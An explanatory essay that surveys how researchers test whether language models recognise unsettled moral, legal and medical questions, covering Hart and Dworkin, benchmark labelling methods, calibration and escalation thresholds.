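# Can language models recognize that a normative question has no settled answer?

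## What it means for a normative question to be unsettled

A normative question asks what someone ought to do, or what a moral, legal or professional rule requires. Many such questions have an agreed answer, but a question is unsettled when no consensus, precedent or authoritative rule establishes its answer, for example because competent people disagree or because the situation is new. Parents, doctors, judges, content moderators and others now put both kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Recognition is a model's ability to tell the two kinds apart, whether that ability shows in its words, its conduct or its probabilities. A model needs this ability to answer the settled questions itself and escalate the rest, meaning pass them to a human expert.

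Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made this example famous and discussed it at length in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone asked whether a visitor may drive a car across the grass should say no, cite the rule and stop. The rule doesn't settle whether a child may drive an electric toy car there, because the people who wrote it never thought about toy cars, and nobody has yet decided whether the quiet of the park should give way to the children's fun. Someone asked about the toy car should say that the rule leaves the question open, give the reasons on each side, and name who could decide it. They may also offer an opinion, as long as the reader can see that it is one.

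### Three situations that call for caution

A model can have good reason to hold back even when a question has a good answer, because sometimes it doesn't know the answer. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical and billing rules. All 28 got a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults wrong, and 25 of them gave the old rule. All 28 got it right when given the text of the current rule, which suggests that looking up the answer fixes this kind of ignorance.

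In other cases, the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.

When a question has no settled answer, neither looking it up nor asking the user for more information helps. Kirichenko and colleagues test for this by considering whether the question would stay unanswerable however many details the user added. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives a legal example in *No Right Answer?* (1978). He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later disputes its validity. The community is split on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators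 had considered the point when they voted, and they are now equally divided on it.

In medicine, the corresponding state is equipoise, in which the evidence does not favour one option and guidelines give no recommendation. Epstein's test contains five immunisation questions of this sort, for which the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

For a moral example, suppose a woman is offered the job abroad that she trained for, but her father will do badly without her daily care. Should she go? She would wrong nobody by asking, and thoughtful friends would give her conflicting advice. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of debate between language models, similarly requires its moral trade-offs to have defensible arguments for both options, while its clear moral cases are meant to have one unambiguous answer.

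A cautious reply can look much the same in all these situations, which makes test results hard to interpret. Researchers often score abstention, meaning that a model declines to give a definite answer, across a mixture of them. Kirichenko and colleagues did so for 20 models on 20 datasets and found that results varied widely around the average. The models did fairly well on questions whose answers are unknown but struggled with every other category. They abstained almost perfectly on one collection of known unknowns and almost never on a medical dataset. Those models are now old, but a good score on missing facts is still weak evidence about how a model handles contested norms, and vice versa.

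### What "settled" can mean

People call a question settled when nearly everyone agrees on it, when an authority has ruled on it, or when the reasons on one side are decisive. These conditions usually hold together, but when only some of them do, it can be unclear whether the question is settled.

Even rulings, which seem the firmest of these grounds, can be provisional. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 can later reach a different result. Steging and Zbiegień (2025) counted 5,902 Chamber cases on the right to a fair trial and 191 from the Grand Chamber in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*. A Chamber judgment binds the parties unless the Grand Chamber overturns it, but for most of these cases nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided. Rulings also go out of date. Epstein's answer key originally took the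 minimum length of preventive treatment after rheumatic fever from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had shortened it in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule.

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about the difference between actual disagreement and disagreement backed by good reasons, because teachers face a version of the same problem. A teacher can teach a claim directly, aiming to persuade pupils that it is true or false, or non-directively, aiming to leave that open. One proposal is to teach a question non-directively when people in fact disagree about it. Disagreement can be measured by counting people, but somebody must decide how many are enough. A small number of people deny that the Holocaust happened, but no sensible history teacher presents it as an open question.

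Robert Dearden proposed a different test in 1981, which Michael Hand took up in 2008 and called the epistemic criterion. On this view, a teacher should present a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason, regardless of how many people dissent.

The epistemic criterion has many critics. *The Controversy Over Controversies* (Warnick and Smith, 2014) objects that it overlooks how many dimensions a controversy has. For some political questions, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a criterion based on whether a question is actively debated in politics. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) finds both of Hand's main arguments defective and keeps the criterion only for momentous propositions, those on which a false belief does serious harm. Hand defends the criterion again in *Revisited* (2026).

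A test of actual disagreement and the epistemic criterion can give opposite answers about the same question. In 1900, the public in most countries disagreed about whether women should have the vote, so the question was unsettled by the first test. Under the epistemic criterion, it may well have been a settled question that many people got wrong. The same conflict arises for a model whenever a loud dispute has weak arguments on one side. If disagreement alone makes a question unsettled, a determined minority can make any question look open. Weighing the reasons on each side avoids that problem, but someone has to do the weighing, and on contested questions people also disagree about who is being unreasonable. In practice, researchers mostly use observable proxies, such as split votes.

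Tillson also points out that a teacher who says "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God" is only disclosing a view, which is weaker than saying "Jesus is the son of God" and so asking the class to accept it. A model can likewise give its opinion on the toy car and still mark the question as unsettled.

### Does an unsettled question have a right answer?

Hart thought that general rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. Language is part of the reason, since "vehicle" plainly covers cars but does not plainly cover roller skates. But Hart thought better drafting could never remove the penumbra, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, which leaves their aims partly unformed. The town had chosen peace over cars but had not decided whether to put peace ahead of toy cars too. Whoever decides the case has to make that choice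 without an answer from the rule, though the decision may be reasonable.

Even a rule's core cases can be unsettled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how the legal theorist Lon Fuller asked in 1958 about a fully working military truck that a group of patriots wants to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. Matching words is therefore not enough to recognize an unsettled question. A model that classified the truck as a vehicle and answered with confidence would have missed the difficulty.

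Dworkin argued that hard legal cases have right answers. Historians may never agree on whether Richard III murdered the princes, but there may still be a fact of the matter. Dworkin mainly attacked the assumption that a legal proposition can be true only if someone could demonstrate it to any rational person who knew the physical and behavioural facts. As a counterexample, he imagined a group who debate facts that the novel David Copperfield leaves unstated, such as whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth. The group accepts a claim if it fits and explains the text better than its denial does. Nobody can prove such a claim, and competent participants disagree, but they have real reasons and can tell stronger arguments from weaker ones.

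On Dworkin's account, law works in a similar way. Tom's contract is valid if the best justification of the existing body of law supports its validity more strongly than its invalidity. Some questions are ties. For example, nothing in Dickens bears on David's blood type, so the group should refuse to answer. But Dworkin expected true ties to be "so rare as to be exotic" in a developed legal system, because it contains so much settled law and political morality offers so many further grounds for preferring one reading.

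Dworkin and Hart disagree about what kind of uncertainty a hard legal case involves. *The Order of Physical Law* (Sichelman, 2025), which applies legal concepts to physics, distinguishes two kinds. In epistemological indeterminacy, a correct legal answer exists but observers don't know it. In ontological indeterminacy, even complete knowledge of the facts and the law would not determine a correct answer. Dworkin would put nearly all hard cases in the first category, and Hart would put many in the second.

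It is hard to decide between them using data on court cases. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used a sample of 102,721 US civil cases to train a system to forecast outcomes from the court record. Richer information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved the forecasts for predictable cases but added little for unpredictable ones. One would expect this result if the law left the unpredictable cases open, but also if the decisive facts never reached the court file.

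A flag (an output that marks a question as unsettled) can be useful even if the dispute between Hart and Dworkin is never resolved. "Competent lawyers disagree about this and no court has ruled" is true of the Sunday contract on either view, and Dworkin says as much when he sets up the case. The views differ on what the person who receives the question has to do. Hart's view is that she must make a choice and should take responsibility for it, whereas Dworkin thinks she must find the answer, which the model's best argument may help her do.

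### Two errors, and how to measure them

A model can present a contested answer as settled. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes one form of this error, in which a model gives a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and let the model decide what the phrase covers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful, but they see harm when this cuts short a deliberation that people should have had.

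A model can also present a settled answer as contested, for instance by telling a driver that opinions differ on whether a car is a vehicle. This error is easy to overlook in a test of only hard questions, because a model that calls every question contested gets a perfect score. Epstein therefore pairs each equipoise question with a settled one on the same topic. A model earns credit only if it gives no directive on the first and commits to an answer on the second.

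The miss rate is the share of unsettled questions that a model fails to flag, and the false-flag rate is the share of settled questions that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model scores nine questions from 0 to 1 for how unsettled they seem. The four unsettled questions get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five settled ones get 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the model flags everything above 0.5, it misses one of the four unsettled questions (a miss rate of 25%) and wrongly flags one of the five settled ones (a false-flag rate of 20%). Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 catches all four unsettled questions but raises the false-flag rate to 40%.

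AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsettled question scores higher than a randomly chosen settled one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the unsettled question scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used this measure to test whether models internally separate the situations that call for caution. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to pick out unanswerable questions in six models. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information did well on another, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. This gap could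 reflect two separate internal signals, but the probes may instead have learned a style of question, because simple word statistics also picked out the questions nobody can answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the signal that word use predicts, the gap narrowed considerably in some models, and they regard the matter as unresolved. Few of their questions were normative.

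A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence should be right. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. In the study by Lera and colleagues, 61% of all forecasts were correct, compared with 95–97% of those that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. A lawyer could rely on these confident forecasts without the law being clear in every case, because some outcomes may be predictable only from who the parties are and how routine the claim is.

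Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from the data a model was trained on. It might catch a question about something as novel as the toy car once was, but an unfamiliar question is not necessarily unsettled. An obscure item in the Australian billing schedule may scarcely appear in the training data, yet it has one correct answer. The morality of abortion remains contested even though it is among the most written-about questions. A filter for unfamiliar questions could easily flag the billing item and miss the abortion question.

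## How researchers decide which questions count as unsettled

To measure how often a model fails to recognize unsettled questions, a researcher needs a list of questions labelled settled or unsettled, and errors in the labels distort the results. If a fifth of the questions labelled unsettled have a clear answer, a model that recognizes every question correctly will appear to miss a fifth of them. Nobody can look up whether a question is unsettled, so every study relies on a proxy, such as a divided vote or a guideline that doesn't address the question.

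### Votes by members of the public

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters vote that the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody was wrong, or that they need more information. The last option helps separate missing facts from disagreement, though it drew only about 2% of the votes in the part of the data for which the team gave a breakdown. The team also made 10,000 "dilemmas" by pairing actions from the anecdotes at random and paying crowd workers to pick the less ethical one. In both collections, a close vote suggests that the question is unsettled.

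Annotators can disagree about a dilemma even when the reasons favor one side. In one dilemma, they compared posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend who doubts where you say you are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that 20% of the annotators judged the piano post less ethical. It is hard to think of an argument for that judgment, and some of these annotators may have misread the question.

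A unanimous vote can also make a question look more settled than it is. In one anecdote, someone tells an insurance salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door, and all seven voters judged the salesperson to be in the wrong. The author's friend, who had no vote, had called the refusal rude. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may not suit another, and the voters all came from a single forum.

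The vote counts are also small, with a median of eight per anecdote and five for most dilemmas. If 80% of a population takes one side of a question, five people drawn at random will be unanimous about a third of the time. Lourie and colleagues also vetted their crowd workers by how well they agreed with one another, which screens out careless workers but can exclude people who honestly disagree.

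Researchers who reuse the votes sometimes discard information about how divided the voters were, which a test of recognition needs. Senthilkumar and colleagues labeled each anecdote "right" or "wrong" by majority vote, which gives a 5–4 split the same label as a 9–0 vote. They acknowledge that this simplifies complex moral situations.

### Dissents in court

A judge's dissent looks like better evidence that a question is unsettled than a stranger's vote does, because judges are experts and usually have to give reasons. Some legal tests therefore use split decisions, in which at least one judge dissents, and one test contains 500 of them. But when a country's highest court decides a case 5–4, the split suggests that the question was open before the ruling, and the ruling then settles it. A tester who uses the case has to ask about the law as it stood before the ruling, or else will penalize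 a model for correctly stating the current law.

Judges also don't always dissent when they disagree. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, call this "dissent aversion". In the US federal courts of appeals, they found fewer dissents where caseloads were heavier, and more where a circuit was larger or its judges were more ideologically diverse. None of these factors is a feature of the legal question. Chance also affects whether a panel splits. If judges as a whole divide evenly on a question, a panel of three drawn at random will be unanimous one time in four.

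Legal scholars faced this problem when they tried to estimate how many cases are easy. Judges tend to say that most of their cases are, whereas economic models predict that parties will settle easy disputes and leave the hard ones to the courts. According to Lera and colleagues, the legal scholar Joshua Fischman showed in 2021 that dissent rates do not establish what share of appellate cases are easy. A low dissent rate could mean that most cases are easy, or that busy or like-minded judges are deciding hard cases without dissenting.

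In earlier work on cases decided by a single judge, Fischman distinguished inconsistency between judges, legal indeterminacy and judicial error. If two judges would decide the same case differently, either the law permits both results or one judge has made a mistake, and their decisions alone don't show which. Fischman concluded that researchers cannot estimate the rates of indeterminacy and error in isolation. A test author faces the same problem with a dissent, which may mean that the question is open or that a judge got a settled question wrong.

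### Missing outcomes and uncertain forecasts

Sometimes the record doesn't contain the outcome a researcher wants to use as a label. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial, and if the parties settle, nobody learns how the court would have ruled. Steging and Zbiegień call this label indeterminacy. They rightly distinguish it from legal indeterminacy, since the law may have been clear in a case that settled.

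To test how much the choice of labels matters, researchers trained models to predict violations of the right to a fair trial, using nine ways of handling cases that the Grand Chamber never reviewed. One method recorded a violation if any of the seven Chamber judges had voted for one. Another kept only the cases on which the judges were unanimous, which assumes that unanimous judges are right. For one ordinary case, the first method led to an average prediction of 0.93 and the second to 0.02. Most of the methods produced models that predicted Grand Chamber decisions poorly, so neither number is strong evidence about the case itself, but the gap shows how much the choice of labels can change a result.

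Lera and colleagues use forecasts instead of judges' votes, so their method also covers ordinary lawsuits that no panel of judges hears. They treat a civil case as hard when their system spreads its probability across a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, and as easy when it puts nearly all the probability on one outcome. Only about one document in twenty led to a near-certain forecast of a win or a loss. They interpret that figure as a lower bound on the share of easy cases, because missing facts alone can make a forecast uncertain.

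An uncertain forecast is a poor label for unsettled law, though it is useful to a lawyer deciding whether to settle. The uncertainty may come from missing facts rather than open law, and waiting for more of the record may not separate the two. Among cases of similar length, the forecasts did not become more certain as filings accumulated, and some facts, such as private negotiations, never enter the record. The recorded outcomes are also imperfect, since the study counts a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when the court record shows only a dismissal.

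### Silent guidelines and invented dilemmas

In medicine, researchers can label a question unsettled when guidelines give no directive on it, as AusClinBench does for equipoise. Anyone can check such a label against the guidelines. But a guideline committee may say nothing because the answer is obvious to every clinician, or because nobody asked it to consider the question. An explicit statement that the evidence is insufficient supports the label much more strongly than silence does.

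Researchers often write moral test questions to be deliberately ambiguous. MoralChoice, a 2023 set of scenarios, includes some meant to be clear and others meant to be ambiguous. Inventing the cases lets researchers control every detail and make sure no relevant facts are missing. But the labels reflect only what the writer intended, and readers may find a supposed dilemma easy. Invented dilemmas may also sound alike, which lets a model pass the test by recognizing their style. Kamiński and colleagues had a similar problem, because simple word statistics could identify their unanswerable questions.

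### Controversy scores from a model

To make labelling cheaper, a team at Apple had a model do the first sort (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023, *DELPHI*). They began with questions from Quora, most of which are plain requests for information. GPT-3.5 scored 466,981 of them from 1 to 5 for controversy. The team then sampled about 29,000, taking roughly a third of the questions scored 4 or 5 and under 2% of the rest.

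Up to five people rated each sampled question without seeing the model's scores. They judged how likely it was to provoke a strong emotional reaction and how likely people were to hold opposing opinions on it. A question counted as controversial if it averaged at least 4 on both. Of the 24,428 questions that the model had scored 4 or 5, only 2,197 (9%) passed.

The questions with low scores are more worrying. The annotators found just 84 controversial ones among 4,772, but low-scored questions made up more than four-fifths of the pool. If the sample was representative, the pool held about 5,900 controversial questions with low scores, compared with about 6,500 with high scores. In the finished dataset, however, the model had scored 96% of the controversial questions highly. A test of recognition built this way will probably make models look better than they are, because it leaves out most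 of the questions that a model failed to spot.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. Agreement between annotators was about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people disagree a good deal about what is controversial. Requiring strong emotion also excludes unsettled questions that people feel calm about. Sun and colleagues give the example of which dog breed is the most cheerful, and the question about the toy car in the park would probably be excluded for the same reason.

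### A panel of reasonable interpreters

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard between counting every vote, which includes careless ones, and relying on the test's author, which gives one person too much say. It defines a rule as ambiguous in a given situation to the extent that reasonable interpreters disagree about it. He, Nadeem and colleagues developed this definition for the written principles that companies use to train models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but it applies equally well to other rules, such as a park's.

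An interpreter judges whether conduct in a given situation complies with a rule. To count as reasonable, an interpreter must rely on the rule's text, use a strategy with some legal or practical support, and reason without contradiction. These conditions restrict how interpreters reason, but not what they conclude. The proposal therefore measures disagreement among people, as the test of actual disagreement does, but it includes only people who reason acceptably, which brings it close to the epistemic criterion.

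He and colleagues measure the disagreement by its entropy. If $p(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach judgment $y$, then, with logarithms to base 2,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

Suppose ten interpreters apply the ban on vehicles in the park:

- All ten say that it covers a car. Then $H = -(1 \times \log_2 1) = 0$.
- They split 8–2 on a bicycle. Then $H = -(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72$.
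- They split 5–5 on the toy car. Then $H = -(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.5\log_2 0.5) = 1$, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no judgment.

Entropy rises steeply with the first few dissenters. One dissenter among ten already gives 0.47, almost half the maximum, so the result depends heavily on who is included in the set.

He and his colleagues filled it in two ways, both with language models. In one experiment, five open models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. In the other, a single model played twelve interpreters, each with a strategy borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose.

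He et al. acknowledge that they chose the twelve strategies ad hoc, and each strategy gets one vote. Adding three more versions of literal reading would make the panel more literal. Leaving out reading by purpose would make Fuller's truck on its pedestal look like an easy case, because it is plainly a vehicle. Narrowing the set of strategies can also raise the entropy, although He et al. write that it can only lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, removing six of the eight majority strategies from the panel that split 8–2 leaves a 2–2 split and raises the entropy from 0.72 to 1.

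Low entropy doesn't show that the underlying moral question is settled either. One of the rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. When the team changed this to a ban on promoting or condoning them, average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a neutral history of torture would comply with the new wording and arguably not with the old. The interpreters now agree on how to read the rule, but the revision didn't settle whether a chatbot ought to speak out against torture in such a reply.

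Agreement among the model interpreters may also reflect shared habits, because the five models came from only three companies and probably learned from much of the same text. On average, all five leaned towards broad readings. Their disagreements may come from one weak model's mistakes. The worst case for a test of recognition is a question that would divide lawyers but that every model answers confidently in the same way. The panel would label it settled, a new model with the same blind spot would get credit for answering it, and only people from outside the panel could catch the error.

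### Labels expire

Whether a question is settled can change after researchers label it. If a court rules on a question tomorrow, a test that still labels it unsettled will penalize a model for giving the right answer. A clinical trial can also end experts' uncertainty about which treatment is better. Questions can also reopen, for instance when a higher court agrees to reconsider a precedent.

Courts and guideline committees announce their changes, but opinion on a Reddit forum can shift without any announcement, and the votes in *Scruples* all date from November 2018 to April 2019. Sun and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on every controversy label and keeping a history of the annotations. For law and medicine, a tester can do better by recording which ruling or guideline each label depends on and checking whether it still stands.

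A model's knowledge also has a cutoff date, so a model that finished training before the toy-car ruling may call the question open because it was open in all its training data. That error comes from out-of-date knowledge, which looking up the ruling would fix, and it is little evidence of whether the model can recognize an open question.

### Why a test needs matched settled questions

Even perfect labels are of limited use if every question is labeled "unsettled". Sun and colleagues tested models only on controversial questions. GPT-3.5 opened 84% of its answers with the phrase "As an AI language model", which they counted as acknowledging the controversy. But a model that habitually opened its answers this way would get the same score without recognizing any controversy.

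Including settled questions in the test would show whether a model habitually calls normative questions unsettled. A model that flags 90 of 100 unsettled questions as unsettled can tell the two kinds apart if it flags only 5 of 100 settled ones, but barely can if it flags 88.

The settled questions also need to resemble the unsettled ones. If the unsettled questions are about God and the settled ones are about how pumps work, a model can separate them perfectly by detecting religion. A better control for a heated question is another of Sun and colleagues' examples, whether it is ever okay to harm someone for no reason, which stirs strong feelings but little disagreement. *Scruples* already contains such controls, because its unanimous and divided anecdotes come from the same forum and follow the same format. The closest controls differ from the unsettled question by a single fact. If a model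 answers plainly about the car and flags the toy car as unsettled, neither the topic nor the style of the question can explain the difference.

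## What a model's confidence can and cannot reveal, in theory

A model might not need to recognize unsettled questions if it knew how likely its own answers were to be wrong. It could answer when it was confident and refer all other questions to a person, and those referrals might include the contested questions. A simple rule determines how confident the model should be before it answers, but the rule assumes that every question has a correct answer. It is hard to say what should replace that assumption when a question has none.

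### The threshold rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for a language model that handles decisions on someone's behalf. The model can act on its own answer or refer the decision to a person. A referral costs $c_l$, which covers the person's time and effort. Acting on a correct answer costs nothing, and acting on a wrong one costs $c_w$, which is larger than $c_l$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, acting on it costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. A referral is therefore cheaper when

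$$c_l < (1-p)\,c_w, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 10 and a referral carries a loss of 1. The threshold for acting is then 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Acting on an answer that is 95% likely to be correct gives an average loss of 0.5, so the model should act. At 80%, the average loss from acting is 2, so it should refer.

The model has to estimate $p$. If its estimates are always 0.1 too high, it will act on answers that are only 80% likely to be correct, at an average cost of 2, when a referral would have cost 1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of such a bias in either direction. Their derivation also assumes that the person always decides correctly. If she errs 5% of the time, a referral costs 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 on average, and the threshold drops to 0.85.

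C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule for a fixed abstention penalty in 1957, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recounts, and returned to the subject in 1970. Later versions don't require anyone to assign penalties to errors and abstentions. One caps the error rate among answered questions and answers as many as possible. Another fixes the share of questions the system must answer and makes as few errors as possible on those. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three versions lead to the same strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below some cut-off. So if a clinic's specialists can review 20 of every 100 cases, the system should send them the 20 with the highest expected loss, which only requires a confidence score that ranks the cases correctly.

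*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this approach to modern neural networks. The method uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. The guarantee holds only if the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system is later used on.

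### What could replace the correct answer

A photograph of a beagle has a correct label, but on Hart's view the question of the toy car in the park has no correct answer until somebody decides it. The probability that a model's answer is correct is therefore undefined rather than low. On Dworkin's view the probability exists, but there is no agreed way to check the answers, so nobody could use labelled examples to choose a cut-off or find out whether the model is overconfident. On either view, the rule can't be applied as it stands.

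DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju get around this by counting an answer as correct when it matches a human's recorded choice. Their data include dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, "where no objectively correct answer exists". They can still report an accuracy for these because each respondent chose someone. This is reasonable, but it changes what the probability is about. A model could predict at least three things in place of the correct answer, and calibration means something different for each.

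A model's confidence could predict **how experts would divide**. A prediction of 60% for "allowed" is then calibrated if 60% of the experts would say "allowed". *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual measure of calibration fails badly here because it treats the majority's answer as the correct one. If experts split 60–40 on each of a hundred questions and a model predicts every split exactly, its preferred answer always matches the majority's. The measure therefore scores the model as 100% accurate but only 60% confident, which gives a calibration error of 0.4.

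Baan and colleagues found the same problem in real data, in which 100 people had judged how the meanings of two sentences relate. A perfect predictor of the human split had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of the language model RoBERTa. A standard correction then reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average distance between its predictions and the human judgments only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. (On a yes-or-no question, predicting 90% when the true share is 60% is a distance of 0.3.) A developer who tuned a model for ordinary calibration could easily wrongly believe that it had learned where people disagree.

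*Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the share of experts who favour an answer is also a poor guide to the probability that the answer is correct. If 101 judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so a 60–40 split is compatible with near certainty. This argument assumes that there is a correct answer and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Independence is doubtful for lawyers who all studied the same cases.

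One can base the threshold rule on expert opinion by counting an action as wrong if the expert who would have received the question would have decided otherwise. If a wrong action is 10 times as bad as a referral, the model should then refer every question on which fewer than 90% of experts would agree with it. This is a bit odd when experts are evenly divided, because the referral yields one expert's view, which the next expert would reject half the time. Referring such a question seems worthwhile mainly if this expert has the standing to decide, or if she will think about the case in a way that the model's prediction of her vote doesn't capture.

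Alternatively, a model could predict **what an authority would decide**, such as a court or the doctor in charge. Its calibration can then be measured in the ordinary way, once the decisions are made. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, did this for children with epilepsy in Uganda, counting a drug regimen as correct if the treating physician had prescribed it. On the half of cases where their system was most confident, it matched the physician 95% of the time, and it could defer the rest to a specialist. What counts as correct in such a system depends on where it is used. When neurologists reviewed the reasoning of general-purpose models on the same task, they traced the errors to Western prescribing habits that don't fit Ugandan practice.

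An authority's decision can be predictable even when the question is unsettled. If the town's only judge reads every statute as strictly as possible, a model might be 95% sure that she will ban the toy car, even though lawyers are evenly divided and a different judge would allow it. A system built to predict her would act on its own answer and never refer the case to someone else. That may be fine for a user who only needs to know whether the child will be fined, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the rule settles the matter.

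Finally, a model could **classify the question as settled or unsettled**, without predicting an answer. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unsettled. If answering an unsettled question alone carries a loss of 10 and a referral carries a loss of 1, the model should refer when $10u > 1$, or $u > 0.1$. The model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the questions to which it gives a $u$ of 0.8 are unsettled according to the tester's labels. This is the most direct approach to recognition, but it has every weakness of those labels, and the calibration can fail if unsettled questions are rarer in use than in the test. It also doesn't measure whether the model knows the answer to a settled question. A model asked about a vaccine rule that changed last month may correctly judge the question to be settled and still answer it wrongly, so it would need to estimate $p$ as well.

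These predictions can differ for the same question. For the toy car, a model might predict that 55% of lawyers would allow it, that the judge is 95% likely to ban it, and that the question is 97% likely to be unsettled, and all three could be well calibrated. A study that reports a model's "confidence" on a contested question therefore needs to specify which prediction the confidence refers to.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its next word don't fit any of these neatly. A model first learns to predict text, so the probability of "yes" after a moral question should reflect how often people who write about such questions answer yes. This is closest to a prediction of how opinion is divided, but it gives more weight to people who write more. Later training changes these probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's results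 for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

### Two sources of entropy

A model's predictions can be evenly split for more than one reason, and researchers try to learn more about the cause by comparing several versions of the model. They can create these versions through separate training runs, different instructions, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) applied dropout to trolley problems in *Dropouts in Confidence*.

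Suppose there are $M$ versions, version $m$ gives the prediction $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average of all the predictions. The entropy of the average then divides into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) \;+\; I$$

The left-hand side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how undecided a typical version is. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which measures how far the versions differ from one another. It is zero if they all give the same prediction. For a yes-or-no question, with entropy in bits:

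| Predictions | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version gives 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give yes with certainty, half give no with certainty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half give yes 90%, half give yes 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Every version gives yes with certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same total, so the average prediction alone can't distinguish them. On the standard interpretation, expected entropy measures uncertainty that more training data wouldn't remove, as with a coin toss, and mutual information measures uncertainty that more data would remove. This doesn't necessarily mean that a question with high expected entropy is unsettled, or that the model just doesn't know the answer when mutual information is high.

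I don't think this conclusion follows, because both quantities come entirely from the model.

Every version of a model may give 50/50 because none of them learned the rule, or because training taught them all to avoid taking sides. Versions may also disagree on a question that really is contested, if each has learned one side of the argument.

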